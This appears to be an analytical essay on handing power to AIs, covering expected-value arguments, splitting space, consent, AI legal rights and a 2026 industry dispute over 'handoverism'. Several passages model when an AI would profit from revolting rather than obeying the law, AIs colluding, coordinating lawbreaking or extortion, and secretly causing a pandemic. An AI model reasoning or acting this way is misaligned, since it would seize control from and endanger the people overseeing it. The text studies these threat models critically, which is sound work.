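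Such large differences are possible because plausible moral theories recommend very different futures. If total well-being is all that matters, the best future might contain enormous numbers of minds whose lives are barely worth living. Critical-level theorists think that adding a life improves the world only if the life is good enough, so they could regard that future as worse than an empty universe. If there are no moral facts to decide between such theories, the AIs would act as a kind of parliament for the views that humans would hold after reflection. For example, if half of humanity would end up caring only about total well-being, that view would get half the seats.

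On these guesses, even a slim chance of success would justify a handoff. If an optimal world is worth 1, a failed handoff 0 and an unguided human future 0.01, handing off is better whenever it has more than a 1 percent chance of producing the optimal world. If the unguided human future is worth 0.4, as in the earlier example, the chance has to be above 40 percent. So the argument depends heavily on a very low estimate of the value of an unguided human future.

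The essay does not recommend a gamble today. It says that current AIs lack stable preferences, and it calls for a period in which humans make the most important decisions in consultation with AIs. One of its tests is to ask professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, but philosophers who disagree about ethics will probably disagree about which AI is good at it. Once an AI passes, people are supposed to ask it whether there are any moral truths, but its answer would not reassure anyone who still doubted its judgement.

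Some people would prefer to let AIs advise while humans keep a veto. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison works well for questions of skill, such as how to stop an epidemic. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, and people who want a veto over AIs often worry that the AIs will have different goals from humans.

To stop one company from building an AI that serves only that company, governments might require the leading AIs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan before they get power. Investigators would check that the AIs had not colluded. This safeguard is weakest against the AIs most likely to form a coalition. Agreement among three human experts is good evidence if they reached their opinions separately, but AIs that are very good at making deals with one another may agree only because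 they made a deal.

The essay's most attractive proposal is to divide space. Humans would control the solar system and a large share of other resources, and govern them by their own values. AIs would use the rest of the universe to create as much value as they could. Mundane Mandy and Galaxy-brain Gavin made a similar bargain, but Bentham's Bulldog adds a reason to expect real people to accept it. Distant resources take a very long time to reach, so people who don't care much about the remote future have little use for them. Most people would object only if the AIs did something ghastly with those resources, such as building giant torture chambers.

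Under this division humans would keep control of their own lives but little else. They would also depend on the AIs to respect the border for millions of years, because a civilization with a million times their resources could cross it at any time. The division is therefore reasonable to offer to AIs that people already trust, but it gives little protection against any others.

Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that a handoff is too permanent by arguing that leaving power with humans can be permanent as well, since humans have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. An early handoff could also include a legal procedure, something like a constitutional convention, through which humans could take power back. But the procedure would work only if the AIs obeyed it and enough people still knew how to run a government. Keeping power is therefore somewhat easier to reverse than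 giving it up, because humans could hand power over later without anyone's permission but could regain it only if the AIs allowed it.

### Who could consent

Consent matters most when people hand over power voluntarily. An adult can give up her own vote but not her neighbour's. If everyone in the world voted on a handover and 60 percent supported it, about 3.2 billion people would still have opposed it. Few people think a treaty needs every citizen's support, but citizens who oppose one can later elect a government that withdraws from it. A permanent handover would remove the chance to reverse the decision, which is usually what makes losing a vote tolerable.

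Later generations cannot vote on a handover that happens before they are born. People have about 130 million children a year, so within 25 years there would be more than 3 billion people who had no part in the decision. Parents also make many choices for their children, including their language and country, but the children can revise most of these as adults. This is a reason to prefer a handover that each generation has to renew. Refusing to hand over power also affects people who cannot vote yet, and some of them might have preferred wiser rulers, but they could still choose a handover later.

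Bentham's Bulldog doubts that consent matters much in its own right, arguing that people already hand power to elected representatives, that nobody asks patients to vote on how to develop cancer drugs, and that few people think it unjust that children cannot vote. These comparisons are incomplete because voters can remove their representatives, patients can refuse a drug, and children can vote once they grow up.

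The essay makes a better argument about who the later generations will be. If digital minds are possible, they may greatly outnumber humans, and excluding them from politics would disenfranchise far more beings than a handoff would. If there were 8 billion humans and 800 billion digital minds, each with one vote, humans would have about 1 percent of the votes, and equal treatment alone would have produced a handoff. Bentham's Bulldog considers this one of the more promising routes to a handoff, and one that fits the liberal tradition.

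Anyone who thinks digital minds could be moral patients will find it hard to object to being outvoted by them once they exist, but much easier to object beforehand. People can decide how many new voters to create and how quickly, and they have no duty to create an electorate that will outvote them. A company that made 800 billion minds in a year would in effect decide the next election, so the result wouldn't count as consent.

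How people come to agree also matters. Suppose the coalition already runs most newspapers, schools and social networks, and 95 percent of people vote to give it the rest. The vote would show that the coalition was persuasive, but it would be better evidence of consent if voters had heard the other side, had a tolerable alternative, and could change their minds later.

### Legal rights as a bargain

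Humans and AIs might avoid the choice between ruling and giving up power by living under the same law. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose this in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They recommend it mainly to protect humans, so their argument does not depend on whether AIs are moral patients.

Salib and Goldstein think that humans and AIs with different goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Humans can switch off an AI they distrust, so the AI has a reason to disable them first. Humans who expect this have a reason to switch it off sooner. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. AIs could then get more of what they want through many years of small trades than through one dangerous attack. A law against cruelty to AIs would do much less to prevent conflict, because it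 wouldn't give them anything they would lose by fighting.

Suppose an AI can earn 3 units a year by trading and expects to do so for 20 years. Obeying the law is worth 60 to it. A revolt would bring 100 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The AI does better by obeying unless the revolt has more than a 60 percent chance of success. If the AI could own nothing, obeying would be worth 0, and it would do better to revolt even with a 1 percent chance of success.

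Humans and AIs could both gain a good deal. Even a paperclip maximiser could buy metal openly, without having to hide what it wanted, and would be safe from sudden deletion. Humans would get its work, a share of the wealth it created, and a much better idea of its goals, because AIs would have less reason to lie about them. If the AIs were aligned, humans would lose almost nothing, since the AIs could give their earnings to the people they served.

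Critics compare letting AIs own property to ending burglary by giving burglars the money. An AI with property will still want things the law forbids. For example, it might profit from secretly starting a pandemic, since AIs don't get sick, and decide to accept a 40 percent chance of being caught. Supporters reply that people also want different things but mostly live together peacefully, because crime usually isn't worth the risk. The critics think this overlooks how strongly most humans want to fit in with the people around them, a desire AIs might not share.

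The bargain also weakens as AIs become stronger. In the example, if human work lost most of its value and trade brought the AI only 1 unit a year, obeying would be worth 20, and a revolt with a 25 percent chance of success would be the better choice for the AI. AIs that coordinate well could all break the law on the same day, when no court could punish them. They might only need to threaten an attack, accept a payment for holding off, and ask for more the following year.

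Even if the bargain works and AIs with rights are less likely to displace people violently, it may only change how humans lose control. AIs that can own property can save, invest and outbid people, which makes lawful displacement more likely. That would still be a great improvement on violence, and humans could add terms of their own, such as a tax that funds a living income for every person. They could also give AIs the rights of a corporation but not the vote.

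Several American states have moved to ban legal status for AIs and to reject the possibility that they are conscious. In AI Frontiers, Heather Alexander argues that it is too early for such bans and that she would rather keep the options open. Someone who is unsure whether a bargain with AIs will ever be necessary has reason to agree, because states would have to repeal a ban before any bargain could begin.

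### The dispute over "handoverism"

People who build AI began to argue publicly about handover in late 2026. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, discussed what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will inevitably replace humans as the main force in society. He said the consensus exists because "people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good (Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In November he published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), and stated that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

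A week earlier, Teslo had described the same outlook after living in San Francisco for three weeks, and called it "handoverism". Teslo's main example is an essay by Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. They might ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could be sure of the AI's benevolence, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

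The dispute reached Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on 25 November. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. They compare this to people having good reason to stop driving once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

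Mills also collected some of Amodei's remarks. In February, Amodei said that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend, but that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using principles derived from human values.

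Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should surrender free will to AI systems and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He added that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. Even if an autocrat could make decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-government. This is a rights-based reply to a consequentialist argument, so it holds even if AIs would govern better.

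In his post, Amodei separates two things he thinks were confused in the Axios report. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AIs complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei accepted that AIs may need limits on how independently they build their successors, and that companies may have to slow or stop some uses while people adjust to losing their jobs.

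The distinction fits some of his earlier remarks better than others. Steering a car or running an intensive care unit is a task, but deciding who gets what in an economy is a large part of a government's job, although Amodei had described an AI doing that only as one possibility. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address those remarks. Many tasks can also add up to governance, since a minister who follows an AI's advice on every budget, appointment and treaty no longer decides much, even though she is still in office.

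People who follow Anthropic disagree about whether to believe Amodei. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the post consistent with everything Amodei had said publicly before. On 5 December Connor Williams answered that support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and pointed to much more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Both could be right, since Amodei's colleagues may not share his views. Axios stood by its report, and Anthropic said it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

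Amodei's rivals had made similar statements. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products as everyone else. All three men run projects that compete for customers and talent, so their statements about each other's intentions are weak evidence, and their statements about their own intentions are not much stronger.

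Mowshowitz thinks the larger problem is that nobody has a good alternative to handover. Apart from not building superintelligent AI at all, he thinks every other plan he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last. Boaz Barak, for example, thinks people could keep control by using aligned AIs to monitor the rest and keeping the aligned ones ahead. Mowshowitz answers that this would need a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" adds that opposing handover in principle is easy, but organisations that rely more on AI have done better. If Mowshowitz and roon are right, a chief executive's sincere opposition would do little to prevent handover.

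The dispute then spread beyond the industry. In the TIME article *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) wrote that the world is approaching a point where key decisions could pass from humans to machines. The word "sovereignty" emphasises who has the right to decide, as Teslo and Amodei also do, rather than whether the decisions would be good.

Others blamed the moral philosophy common at AI companies. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Hendrycks argued that a large fraction of the people developing AI are utilitarians or lean that way, and that they might risk human extinction for a universe of blissful AIs. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), Williams made a similar complaint about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has strong links to AI safety. It is fair to object when a small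 group takes that risk for everyone. But an unwelcome conclusion does not refute impartiality, since slave owners would also have disliked what impartial utilitarians concluded about slavery.

Nobody has good figures for how many people support handover. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community does, with even more support inside AI companies, but this is one writer's impression. Ball told Axios that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, and added that people who hold it don't always think it is good. An estimate that counts both people who want a handover and people who only expect one is little help in judging what anyone is trying to bring about.

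### What the public accepts

Public opinion is better measured, though mostly on other questions. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Differences in wording may explain part of that range. Democrats were more worried than Republicans in the polls that reported results by party.

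A person's preferred pace of AI progress doesn't determine whether they would eventually accept AI rule. Some people oppose AI for unrelated reasons. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites, 57 percent of Americans opposed building a data center in their community, and 77 percent worried that such centers would raise electricity prices. Cheaper power might win over some of these people without changing their views on who should govern.

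The polling firm Blue Rose Research came closer to the question when it asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI developers describe. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that the respondents did not find Silicon Valley's utopias desirable. Williams likewise calls handover extremely unpopular with the public. This is strong evidence against the claim that humanity has already agreed to a handover, or would agree if asked tomorrow. It is weaker evidence about what people would accept after living with capable AIs for twenty years, and Americans can't consent for people in other countries.

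Opinions might also depend on the terms. Someone who rejects rule by a godlike AI might accept the division of space, or a trial period that people could vote to end. But some people would object on any terms. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, told Axios that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". A voter who agrees with him would still object even if she learned that the agents would govern better.
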